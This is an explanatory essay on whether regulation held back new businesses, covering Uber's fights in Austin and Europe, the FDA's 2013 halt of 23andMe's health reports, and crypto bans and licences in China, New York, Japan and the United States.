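In November 2015, as the Austin city council debated new rules, Uber used its app to campaign against council member Ann Kitchen. The council passed its ordinance in December. It required each ride-hailing company to apply to the city for permission to operate and to have 99 per cent of its drivers comply with fingerprint checks, according to the local newspaper Community Impact. The companies responded with a petition for looser rules that gathered more than 25,000 certified signatures, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The council had to either adopt their proposal or put it to the voters, and it chose a vote.

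Uber and Lyft spent about $9 million on the campaign. On 7 May 2016 voters rejected their proposal by 56 per cent to 44, on a turnout of about 17 per cent (Austin Monitor, *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated*, 2016). The companies stopped service on 9 May, almost nine months before the 1 February 2017 deadline for all drivers to have passed the fingerprint checks (The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?*). About 10,000 drivers lost the work, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against occupational licensing (*Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working After Austin Voted*, 2016).

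Within hours of the vote, Texas legislators announced plans for a statewide law, although their session was months away. Meanwhile, several smaller companies, including RideAustin, Fasten and Fare, served the city and followed its fingerprint rule. Governor Greg Abbott signed the state law on 29 May 2017, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin's streets the same day, the Los Angeles Times reported. The law required companies to hold a state licence, pay an annual fee, and run local, state and national criminal checks, but it did not require fingerprints. Austin could no longer license the companies or their drivers.

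The companies' petition and $9 million in spending failed to win over Austin, even though they had thousands of drivers and many more riders there. The Texas legislature, which was friendlier to the companies, reversed the result. Most legislators were Republicans and Austin was the state's most liberal city, so they risked little politically by overruling it.

Uber's departure from Austin is also poor evidence that fingerprinting made ride-hailing unworkable. The local companies operated with fingerprint checks, though they were much smaller. On the day of the vote, Mekelburg (2016) reported in the Texas Tribune that Uber was still operating in Houston, which also required fingerprints, although Lyft had left and Uber was threatening to follow. The checks do slow the recruitment of part-time drivers, which matters a great deal to a company that depends on having a car nearby. But Uber also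 had a reason to leave that went beyond Austin, because other cities were debating the same rule.

### Why Germany held

Uber opened in Berlin in January 2013 with a luxury service that caused no trouble. It launched UberPop in April 2014, and local taxi firms sued at once. When UberPop reached Hamburg in July, an injunction followed within days. In September, Taxi Deutschland, which ran the taxi trade's own hailing app, won a nationwide injunction. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and taxi companies ran stings to catch its drivers, who faced heavy fines. In March 2015 the state court in Frankfurt confirmed the nationwide ban.

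Thelen attributes the outcome to how the German taxi trade was organised. Its national associations could act together quickly, which stopped Uber from playing cities off against one another. The early injunctions kept drivers away, so passengers faced long waits, even in Munich. Uber therefore never acquired the loyal riders it used against American politicians. The dispute also stayed in courts and government offices, where the taxi trade could present it as a matter of obeying the law. Ministers from both main parties sided with the taxi trade.

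Thelen coded 631 newspaper articles, published up to June 2016, to check which issues and groups dominated each country's debate. Taxi associations appeared in 58 per cent of the German articles and 23 per cent of the American ones. Newspapers may give more coverage to whichever side is already winning, so the counts are weaker evidence of why the three conflicts ended as they did.

Deerfield and Elert found that lightly regulated American states legalised Uber faster, but this pattern does not hold across countries. Germany and the United States both regulated taxis tightly before Uber arrived, yet they treated it very differently. Sweden removed its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990 but ended up with stricter rules for Uber than most American states had.

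In Sweden the argument was about tax. Taxi meters gave the tax agency a record of what drivers earned, but Uber's passengers paid through the app, and the money went through Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands. Drivers set their meters to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however long the trip was. Unions joined the taxi companies in complaining, because taxes pay for most Swedish social benefits. Uber gave up UberPop in May 2016 and carried on with commercially licensed drivers. A government commission then proposed replacing the compulsory taximeter with equipment that could send trip data from the app to the authorities.

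The German case fits Barry and Pollman's conditions closely, because the ban was national, it came from a court, and the penalties fell on individual drivers. It also fits Thelen's account of well-organised opponents who moved fast, and three countries are too few to separate the two explanations. Denmark helps a little, because Uber started there in 2014 and had more than two years to build a following before it withdrew in 2017 in response to a new taxi law that required fare meters and seat sensors. Growing quickly was not enough when the national parliament wrote the rules and no friendlier legislature sat above it.

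The European Union might have overridden national taxi rules, as Texas overrode Austin's. The European Commission was fairly sympathetic to Uber and argued that governments should ban such services only as a last resort. But in December 2017 the European Court of Justice held that Uber was providing a transport service, which left each country free to apply its own taxi rules. If the court had accepted that Uber was merely a digital intermediary, national bans would have been much harder to defend.

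### What the rules changed

Where licensing rules stayed in force, they mostly changed who could drive for Uber. UberPop, which used unlicensed drivers, disappeared from the rich countries of Europe, but Uber kept operating in most of them with commercially licensed drivers. The Netherlands is typical. Uber launched UberPop there in 2014, lost in court that December and abandoned the service in late 2015, while its licensed drivers in Amsterdam kept working. In Germany, by the time Thelen wrote, Uber offered licensed drivers in Munich and ordinary taxis in Berlin. It has since grown again by working with licensed hire-car companies.

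Denmark came closest to losing Uber altogether. The company was absent for more than seven years, returned in 2025 through a licensed Danish taxi firm, and then agreed to buy Dantaxi, one of the country's largest taxi companies. While Uber was away, passengers went without its cheap part-time drivers but still had taxis. A taxi licence doesn't prevent a firm from taking bookings by phone app. European passengers missed out mainly on lower fares and extra cars at busy times, and the size of that loss depends on how many unlicensed drivers would have signed up.

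The companies won in the United States, but 24 of the 35 regimes that Goodin and Moran reviewed required them to hold a permit, with annual fees from $500 in Montana to more than $111,000 in Colorado. Thirty required background checks on drivers, but only five required drivers to get their own permit. The states kept a lighter version of the screening and moved most of the responsibility for it from the driver to the company, while dropping the limit on the number of vehicles that had made medallions valuable.

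It is hard to establish whether the lighter screening left passengers less safe. Wen and colleagues cite 102 alleged assaults and 395 alleged cases of sexual harassment involving Uber and Lyft drivers in 2014 and 2015, but give no comparable count for taxis.

Regulators obtained something of clear value on insurance, which all 35 regimes dealt with. Drivers' personal policies often excluded paid work, so a pedestrian hit by a driver waiting for a booking might have received no compensation. In 2015 Uber, Lyft and many insurers agreed on a model law requiring $1 million of liability cover from the moment a driver accepted a trip, and a smaller amount while the driver waited for one. The companies needed legal status and the insurers needed to know who was liable, so both had reason to settle.

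In August 2018, three years after de Blasio's retreat, New York also regained some control over the number of cars when the city council capped ride-hailing vehicles. The council could do this even though Uber was by then much too popular to remove from the city.

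## What happened when the FDA halted 23andMe's health reports?

23andMe had sold DNA tests by post since 2007. Customers mailed in a tube of saliva and read their results on the company's website. When the FDA told 23andMe to withdraw this product, its main one, the company did so within two weeks. Uber, also a well-funded Californian company, ignored taxi regulators in dozens of American cities and mostly got the laws it wanted.

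### Why a tube of spit counted as a medical device

Under American law, a product can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or prevent disease. 23andMe's website advertised "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" and called the service a "first step in prevention". Because of these claims, the FDA classed the kit and reports together as a device in its warning letter *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013).

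Besides listing genetic variants, the reports gave customers a percentage chance of getting a disease. 23andMe calculated it from how common the disease was, how much each variant shifted the odds and the customer's ethnic background (Krol, 2014, *23andMe Pursues Health Research in the Shadow of the FDA*). The FDA wanted evidence that the laboratory read the DNA correctly (analytical validity) and that the interpretation was sound (clinical validity). Krol considers the first fairly easy to prove and the second much harder.

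The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a class II device can usually file a 510(k), an application showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device goes into class III, which requires much more clinical evidence, unless the FDA agrees to put it in a lower class through de novo classification.

23andMe filed 510(k)s for a few of its reports in July and September 2012 but never supplied the further information the FDA requested. The FDA said it had held more than 14 meetings with the company since 2009 and had heard nothing from it after May 2013. Meanwhile, 23andMe began advertising on television. Krol suspects the company was betting that it could escape device regulation altogether. *23andMe's Wojcicki* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reports that Anne Wojcicki, the chief executive, admitted only that the company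 had fallen behind schedule and failed to communicate.

On 22 November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately until it had authorisation. It gave the company 15 working days to explain what it had done, and threatened it with product seizures, injunctions and fines. The agency worried most that customers might act on a wrong result. A woman wrongly told that she carried a BRCA gene variant that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer might have her breasts removed. A patient taking the blood thinner warfarin might change the dose. Misha Angrist, a genomics policy scholar at Duke University, called the surgery scenario "borderline absurd", and other critics said that patients would get a second test first.

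### Twenty-three months

23andMe (2013) announced on 5 December that new customers would receive only ancestry information and their raw genetic data. People who had bought kits before the letter kept their health reports, and later buyers could claim a refund.

23andMe launched in Britain in December 2014 without many of the reports that had worried the FDA, according to BioCentury's *23andMe sales and marketing update*. Britain therefore got health reports ten months before they returned to the United States.

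On 19 February 2015 the FDA authorised 23andMe to sell a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that healthy carriers can pass on to their children. The test had no predicate (a similar device already legally on the market), so the agency had converted the company's 510(k) into a de novo request, according to Medical Xpress' *23andMe authorized by FDA to market first direct-to-consumer genetic test* (2015). The FDA put similar carrier tests in class II and announced that it intended to exempt them from review before sale. 23andMe held back the Bloom results until it had more reports to offer, according to Chemistry World's *FDA approves single disease genetic test and clears pathway for similar devices*. It relaunched on 21 October 2015 with 36 carrier reports, at $199, up from $99.

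New American customers had gone 23 months without health reports. They waited longer for most of the old product, because the relaunched service covered risks to customers' children but not customers' own risk of disease. In April 2017, nearly three and a half years after the letter, the FDA authorised risk reports for ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. Reports on three BRCA variants followed in March 2018 and on drug responses that October, according to 23andMe's timeline.

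The company caused some of the wait, since its 2012 applications lapsed when it stopped answering the FDA. It is also hard to say how much of the price rise came from regulation. Krol notes that observers had long suspected 23andMe of selling kits cheaply to build a database it could sell to drug companies, which would make $99 a promotional price.

### The missing million

In December 2012, 23andMe had 180,000 customers, and executives hoped that cutting the price from $299 to $99 would bring the total to a million during 2013 (Fortune's *23andMe wants to change the face of health care* (2012)). Krol gives the target as early 2014. The company announced its millionth customer on 18 June 2015, well over a year after either target.

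The FDA did not cause most of that gap. When the company stopped selling health reports in December 2013, it had just over 500,000 customers, according to Wojcicki's post quoted in *23andMe Stops Providing Health Information And Submits To FDA Review*. It had needed to add 820,000 in a year and had added about 320,000, so it would have missed the target even if the FDA had not acted. At its average 2013 pace, it would have reached one million customers in the summer of 2015, which is when it did.

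But sales were probably accelerating before the letter. Wojcicki told the Associated Press in 2014 that they had fallen by half since November 2013 (CBS News' *23andMe recovering from health regulation setbacks*). If the letter halved sales for the whole 18 months between December 2013 and June 2015, the company would otherwise have made the same sales in nine months and reached a million customers around September 2014. Nine months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the delay. It attributes the whole fall to the FDA, but 23andMe was also competing with AncestryDNA, which reached a million customers a month after 23andMe did.

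The order also explains little of the company's later decline. Customers need only one DNA test, and law professor Hank Greely argues in *What went wrong at 23andMe* (2025) that the market for genealogical information is large but finite.

### The cost of going first

Ariel Dora Stern's research suggests that a first-of-its-kind test would have waited longer than its successors even if 23andMe had answered every FDA letter. Her *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014) measured how long the FDA took to approve high-risk devices between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer under review than the second. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a device to market. She found the opposite for drugs. The first drug for a disease was approved in 19.3 months, compared with an average of 23.5 months.

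The FDA might take longer to approve a new device because its reviewers do not understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what an application should contain. To separate these explanations, Stern looked at devices whose technology the FDA already knew but which it had put in a new category after a design change, such as later types of implantable defibrillator, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. These devices also took longer to approve, and once Stern accounted for the new category, new technology added no further delay. She then looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published formal guidance after approving several examples. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, though some of that fall may reflect the experience reviewers had gained by the time they could write guidance.

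The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports that small firms are less likely to be pioneers, which suggests that the extra wait deters them. Rogers (2023) found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device, innovation in those types increased, especially among small and inexperienced firms. Stern's sample contains only approved devices, so it misses products that firms abandoned while waiting or never started.

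Waiting also has benefits. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European medical device rules and found signs that the stricter American testing gave buyers valuable information about the products but delayed their entry to the market.

23andMe's tests fit Stern's explanation, although they ended up in class II and so fall outside her sample. The FDA authorised one carrier test 15 months after its warning letter. By then it had decided what evidence such a test needed, so the company could launch 36 of them eight months later, and any competitor could follow the same path.

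### Five-dollar reports

23andMe's customers could still download their raw data, a file listing the DNA letters at about 600,000 places in their genome. For $5, the website Promethease compared this file with published research and returned a report within minutes, sorted into "Bad news" and "Good news". Tens of thousands of people were using such sites by October 2014, according to a Technology Review article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Personal genomics Wiki databases are next target for regulators* (2014).

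Companies got around regulation by splitting the service. One company read the DNA without making medical claims, and another made the claims without testing anybody. *Consuming Genomics*, a law review article, shows that the industry had begun to divide this way before 23andMe withdrew its reports.

The FDA left the arrangement alone. Krol reports that the agency had signalled it did not want to stop companies giving people their raw data. The interpretation sites were also hard to regulate, because they need no laboratory, draw on public databases and can operate from any country. *Third party interpretation of raw genetic data* (Badalato, Kalokairinou and Borry, 2017) listed 29 of them and found that regulators had paid them little attention. Years later, *Polygenic Scores in the Direct-to-Consumer Setting* still described the American position on these services as unclear.

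The reports were often wrong about the most serious findings because of the chips that consumer companies use to read DNA. Software groups many people's samples by their signal on the chip and assigns each group a genotype. This works very well for common variants, but when only one person in a batch has a variant, it is hard to distinguish from noise.

Weedon, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants*, checked chip results for 49,908 British volunteers against full sequencing, which is far more accurate. For common variants, the chips were right more than 99 per cent of the time. For variants found in fewer than one person in 100,000, sequencing confirmed only 16 per cent of the chips' findings. The chips flagged dangerous BRCA variants in 889 people, of whom only 37 (4.2 per cent) had them. That figure understates the main chip's accuracy, because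 an older chip used on only 4,037 of the volunteers produced most of the false alarms. About 17 per cent of the main chip's BRCA findings were correct, so a positive result was still usually wrong. Both chips also missed many real carriers.

Those volunteers had not used 23andMe, but Weedon and colleagues also examined 21 people who had. For 20 of them, the raw data falsely showed at least one rare disease-causing variant.

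Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues (2018), in *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests*, studied 49 patients whose doctors had sent samples to a clinical laboratory to check a finding in their raw data. The laboratory could not confirm 40 per cent of the variants. Testing companies or interpretation services had labelled eight variants as raising risk, but the laboratory classed seven of them as harmless and the eighth as of unknown significance. The researchers worked for the laboratory, which sells confirmation tests, and patients whose doctors order a second test are not typical users. The laboratory confirmed all 13 findings of the three BRCA variants common among Ashkenazi Jews, while eight of the other BRCA findings were false. In 2018 the FDA authorised 23andMe to report exactly those three variants. Its review approved results that the chip could read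 reliably, whereas customers who used the raw data got reliable and unreliable results together.

The surgery scenario was more plausible than Angrist thought. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, a guide for doctors in the BMJ, describes Aoife, who sent raw data from an ancestry test to an interpretation service and was told that she had a dangerous BRCA1 variant. A surgeon booked her operation before a genetics clinic retested her and found that she did not have the variant. The second test prevented an unnecessary operation, as the FDA's critics had predicted, but only after the surgeon had acted on the first result.

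For people who took this route, the FDA's order probably made things worse, since companies tend to check the variants in their reports more carefully than the rest of the raw data. But tens of thousands of users are a small share of the 650,000 customers 23andMe had by March 2014, and some would have used the sites anyway. *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services* (Wang, Cahill and colleagues, 2017) found that, of 321 users surveyed, 67 per cent wanted to learn about their ancestry and 62 per cent about their health.

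### Why 23andMe obeyed

For six years, 23andMe sold its health reports without FDA authorisation. It continued after the FDA told it that the reports needed authorisation, and it advertised for more customers while its application lapsed. After the FDA declared their tests to be medical devices, many of its competitors had either started requiring a doctor's order or collapsed, and by 2013 23andMe was the only company still selling such reports. Then, in November 2013, the FDA threatened to enforce the law.

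23andMe had little leverage over the FDA. The agency regulated its product nationwide, so the company could not move to a friendlier city or ask a state legislature to overrule the regulator. The FDA could also seize the kits and go to court, which a company cannot treat as a running cost the way Uber treated its drivers' fines. And customers who buy one test and check the results now and then are a much weaker political force than Uber's weekly riders.

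23andMe also had less to lose by obeying than Uber would have had. It could keep selling ancestry tests and building its database, and during the ban it signed deals giving the drug companies Pfizer and Genentech access to its research. Its plans in medicine would depend on the FDA's goodwill for decades. Wojcicki hired four executives from the health sector and later said that working with the FDA had made 23andMe a better company. She had strong reason to flatter the regulator, though the relaunched reports had at least been tested to see whether customers understood them.

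### The laboratories the FDA left alone

The FDA was much more lenient with laboratory-developed tests, meaning tests that a single laboratory designs and runs itself, such as a hospital's own genetic test. For decades the agency maintained that these tests were medical devices but used enforcement discretion to let laboratories sell them without approval. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services regulated the laboratories instead, under a separate law on laboratory quality. 23andMe's contract laboratory also met that law's standards, as Wojcicki pointed out in December 2013, but the FDA did not extend its leniency to tests sold directly to the public. So 23andMe needed FDA clearance for each BRCA variant it reported, and had clearance for 44 by August 2023, while clinical laboratories could read BRCA1 and BRCA2 in full and report to doctors without asking the FDA.

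In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended this exception over four years. Two laboratory associations and their allies sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge, Sean Jordan, struck down the whole rule. Steven Gonzalez, one of the lawyers on the winning side, reports the decision in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (2025). Jordan held that Congress had dealt with laboratory tests in the law on laboratory quality, and had given the job of regulating them to a different agency.

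The FDA removed the rule's wording from its regulations on 19 September 2025. In the accompanying economic analysis, it conceded that the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits and that the agency's figures omitted any effect on innovation (Gonzalez's *Ten Words We Won’t Miss* (2025)).

Decades of leniency had allowed a large industry to grow, with the money and motive to sue. 23andMe never challenged the FDA's view that its service was a device, so no court ruled on it. The 2025 judgment might not have helped the company, because it sent kits to people's homes and used an outside laboratory, but it shows that the FDA's authority over genetic testing was less secure than it appeared from the 2013 letter.

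## Did bans and licences hold back cryptocurrency?

The FDA could end 23andMe's health reports with a letter because one company sold them, but no company runs Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency. Thousands of computers around the world each keep a copy of its ledger, the record of who owns which coins. Miners, the owners of specialised machines, compete to add the next batch of transactions by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. The software resets the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks, so if half the machines disappear, the puzzle gets easier and the remaining miners keep adding transactions.

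Regulators have more power over the businesses around the ledger. Most people buy coins through an exchange, a company that trades them for ordinary money and often holds them for its customers. Exchanges need banks, and mines need buildings and a lot of electricity. Most stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, come from a named issuer that holds dollars or government bonds to back them.

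Code already running on a ledger is much harder to stop. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. Courts in the Netherlands and the United States have since convicted two of its developers, but the program kept running. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction code that nobody owns or can change.

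### China's mining ban

In 2021 China banned all cryptocurrency trading and mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to GulfBase (2025). Officials targeted physical sites, and Fortune (2021) reported that 26 mining hubs closed in Sichuan province alone. The ban is an unusually good natural experiment because anyone can estimate the network's total computing power, or hashrate, from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Hashrate is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

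China's share of world bitcoin mining was falling before the crackdown of June 2021. It went from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). World hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June, and China's reported share dropped to practically nothing in July and August (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). The share jumped back to 22.3 per cent in September and was 21.1 per cent in January 2022 (Cambridge Judge Business School 2022, *Bitcoin mining*).

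Miners could not have secretly built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in one month, so either the zero or the rebound must be partly wrong. The error comes from the way Cambridge gathers the data. Miners usually join pools, which combine their guesses and share the winnings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools use their members' internet addresses to work out how much hashrate comes from each country, and send Cambridge the totals. Cambridge then assumes that the rest of the world's hashrate is distributed in the same way. The sampled pools had 32 to 38 per cent of world hashrate, and most had once been headquartered in China.

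A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country. Cambridge's map showed Germany with 3 per cent of world mining in January 2022 and Ireland with 2 per cent, though the researchers knew of no real mining in either place. They think many Chinese miners hid behind foreign servers just after the ban, then switched to local ones as they grew more confident. A distant server delays miners' answers and costs them some winnings, so they have a reason to switch back.

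The fall in June is much harder to dismiss, because false addresses do not change the world total. Most Chinese machines really did stop, but where they restarted is less certain. World hashrate recovered by 20 per cent over July and August. Rauchs took this as a sign that some machines had moved abroad, but some may have been running in China under German or Irish addresses.

Many machines did leave. The American share of hashrate rose from 16.8 per cent in April 2021 to 35.4 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled. World hashrate bottomed out at 57 EH/s on 27 June and had almost regained its earlier level by late December. The ban therefore set back the growth of Bitcoin's computing power by about six months, and users noticed little because of the two-weekly difficulty adjustment. The ban may also have increased the world's emissions. Many Chinese miners had moved their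 machines to Sichuan in the rainy season to use cheap hydropower, and Cambridge Judge Business School cites research suggesting that Bitcoin's carbon footprint worsened after they left China.

Cambridge has no pool data after January 2022, and more recent estimates come from the industry. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts China at 12.2 per cent, or about 115 EH/s, 8 per cent less than a year earlier. China ranks third among mining countries on this estimate, after the United States and Russia. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners. Luxor combines data from pools with machine sales and the use of its mining software, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Another data firm, CryptoQuant, put China at 15 to 20 per cent in late 2025 (LexisNexis 2025), when Luxor's figure was 14.1 per cent.

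Estimates differ widely even for a single event. In December 2025 a former mining executive posted that a new crackdown in Xinjiang had taken about 100 EH/s of computing power off the Bitcoin network. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 EH/s.

China's share of world mining has fallen from nearly half to an eighth, so by that measure the ban worked fairly well. But world hashrate was only about 150 EH/s in early 2021, so China's 46 per cent came to roughly 70 EH/s. If Luxor is right, Chinese miners have more computing power now than when mining was legal. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the miners may still be using less electricity than before, which was one of Beijing's aims.

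### New York's BitLicense

Since June 2015, New York has required companies that hold virtual currency for New Yorkers, or exchange it for ordinary money, to have a "BitLicense" from the state's Department of Financial Services. The state wrote the rules after the failure of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoins (Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016)).

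The application form was 31 pages long and asked for written policies on money laundering, cybersecurity and privacy, and for the life histories of directors and stockholders, according to Orrick's *August 10 Deadline Set for New York Virtual Currency Firms* (2015). Lawyers told Reuters that a finished application could reach 500 pages, including executives' fingerprints. The state charged $5,000, but the exchange Coinsetter spent nearly $50,000 on applying, and another exchange, Bitstamp, reported spending about twice that (Roberts 2015, *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York*). Companies also complained that they would need new approval for each new service.

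Roberts names ten companies that withdrew from New York around the August 2015 deadline, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. He also names ShapeShift, which had withdrawn two months earlier. Some moved out of the state, while others stopped serving New Yorkers. Kraken, which is based in San Francisco, said the licence cost more than the New York market was worth. Another 22 companies applied for a licence, including most of the best-funded ones.

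The department then handled applications very slowly. Its head left soon after the rules took effect, as did several of the staff who understood them. By October 2016 it had granted two licences, denied four applications and left fifteen pending, while four applicants had withdrawn. In May 2018, nearly three years after the rules began, it had granted only four licences (Wieczner 2018). But most companies already operating in New York could continue while they waited. Coinbase, for example, served New Yorkers throughout and got its licence in January 2017. A start-up with no existing business in the state had no such protection, and even the companies that could continue had trouble raising money.

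Approvals came faster after 2020, when the department introduced conditional licences and let licensed exchanges list some new tokens themselves (CoinGeek). New York had granted about 40 BitLicenses by May 2026, when Mastercard received one (The Block, *Mastercard secures New York State BitLicense*, 2026). Some companies still take years to use their licences. The trading platform eToro, for example, got one in 2023 but began offering cryptocurrency in New York only in 2026.

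Of the large American exchanges, Coinbase and Gemini stayed in New York, while Kraken left and has not returned. Finder, a comparison site, lists New York among the few states where residents cannot use Kraken. Binance.US, the American affiliate of the world's largest exchange, does not accept New Yorkers either. Kraken's parent company may be gaining access to the state by another route. In December 2026 it won conditional approval for a federally supervised trust bank (EconoTimes' *Kraken Prime Gets Conditional OCC Approval for Federal Crypto Custody* (2026)), and a federal charter can spare a company some state licensing. However, the charter would cover storing coins for clients and would not by itself open Kraken's retail exchange to New Yorkers.

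New Yorkers therefore lost choice more than access. It is hard to say whether they got better protection in return. A state audit found "limited assurance" that the department was adequately vetting and supervising licensees (Blockworks' *New York comptroller says the financial regulator 'needs to do more'*).

The department did gain real power over the companies it had licensed. In February 2023 it ordered Paxos, a New York company, to stop issuing Binance USD, a stablecoin with about $16 billion in circulation worldwide. The department had found failings in Paxos's oversight of its dealings with Binance, and Paxos settled for $48.5 million in 2025 (Aganga-Williams 2026, *Financial Crime 2026*). New York had much less success with Tether, an offshore company that issues the largest stablecoin and had not accepted the state's supervision. A settlement with the state's attorney general barred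 Tether from doing business with New Yorkers in February 2021, when it had about $35 billion of tokens in circulation. By the middle of 2025 it had about $160 billion, and many Binance USD users had moved to its coin.

### Exchanges without a home

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in Shanghai in 2017, weeks before China ordered its exchanges to close. The company moved to Japan. In March 2018 Japan's Financial Services Agency warned it for operating without registration, so Binance announced a move to Malta. In February 2020 Malta's regulator said that Binance had no authorisation there, and Zhao began saying that the company had no headquarters. This was simple regulatory arbitrage. Each country's rules applied to companies that were located there or served its residents, and Binance tried to make it seem that neither was true of it. It could keep this up because it needed little from any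 one country except customers.

Binance could easily keep customers in places it had officially left. Until 2021 anyone could open an account with only an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day, worth tens of thousands of dollars at that year's prices. Customers could get around any blocking by location with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. In 2019 Binance announced that it would stop serving Americans on its main exchange and set up Binance.US for them. American prosecutors later showed that staff had helped the biggest American traders stay by encouraging them to register through foreign companies or hide their location. Binance also kept customers in China despite the country's trading ban. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that they had traded $90 billion on the exchange in a single month.

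On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking the laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transfer and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned and later served four months in prison. American prosecutors had leverage that Malta and Japan lacked, because they could threaten Zhao personally and because Binance had wanted American customers enough to break the law for them. Even so, the guilty plea came six years after the company was founded, by which time Binance was the largest exchange in the world, as it still is. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. That December, Binance finally obtained full authorisation for its global exchange, in Abu Dhabi.

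FTX, founded in 2019 by the American Sam Bankman-Fried, went offshore more openly. It started in Hong Kong and moved in 2021 to the Bahamas, which had recently passed a law for digital-asset businesses and registered FTX under it. FTX therefore had a licence, but the Bahamas had few staff to check what a company of that size was doing. FTX had been lending its customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing and the company filed for bankruptcy.

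### The customers who got their coins back

FTX also owned a small exchange in Japan, where the rules were much stricter. Japan had required exchanges to register since April 2017, in response to the collapse of Mt. Gox. But in January 2018 thieves took about $530 million of cryptocurrency from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange which the law allowed to operate while the regulator considered its application. Japan then tightened the law. From May 2020 exchanges had to keep customers' assets separate from their own, hold customers' cash in trust, and store at least 95 per cent of customers' coins offline.

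On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Japan's financial regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan's customers began withdrawing their money on 21 February 2023, while FTX's other customers waited until February 2025 for the first payments from the bankruptcy.

Other customers also got much less than Japanese customers, who could take back the coins themselves. The bankruptcy valued everyone else's coins at their price in November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $17,000. The first payments came to about 119 per cent of that, or roughly $20,000 per bitcoin, at a time when a bitcoin cost about $95,000.

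Japan's rules also had drawbacks. They kept Binance out from 2018 until 2023, when it returned after buying a small registered exchange, much as Uber returned to Denmark through a licensed taxi firm. Exchanges also needed a review before they could list a new coin, so Japanese customers had fewer to choose from. The collapse of FTX, whose own token lost nearly all its value within days, suggests that many of the coins they missed were not worth much.

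### Changing the law in Washington and Brussels

The United States had no federal licence designed for cryptocurrency exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and other investments, argued that most tokens were securities and that companies trading them needed to register. In June 2023 it sued Coinbase for not registering. Coinbase replied that the existing registration did not fit its business and that the SEC had refused to write suitable rules.

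Like Uber, the industry responded with political pressure, but it spent more money. Its main political committee, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and a group that Coinbase had launched urged cryptocurrency owners to contact their representatives. After President Trump took office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and a similar one against Binance in May. Congress had not changed securities law, so the companies still depended on enforcement discretion, which another administration could withdraw.

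In July 2025 crypto companies also won the GENIUS Act, which created a licence for stablecoin issuers. An issuer needs approval from a federal or state regulator and must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. Large parts of the industry had asked for the law. A federal licence made their tokens respectable to banks and shops, and the reserve rule suited companies that already earned interest on such assets.

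The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, which would settle which tokens the SEC oversees and which belong to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator the industry prefers. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025. According to Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026), the two agencies issued a joint interpretation of the existing law in March 2026, and the bill cleared committee in May. It then missed a 4 July target for the president's signature. Mathew (2026), in *CLARITY Act Stalls*, lists the disputes that kept it short of the 60 Senate votes it needed: ethics rules, the treatment of "decentralised" services that no company runs, and whether stablecoins may pay a return, which banks fear would draw away their deposits. On 15 September 2026 a procedural vote to advance the bill failed in the Senate (PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking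 Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026)).

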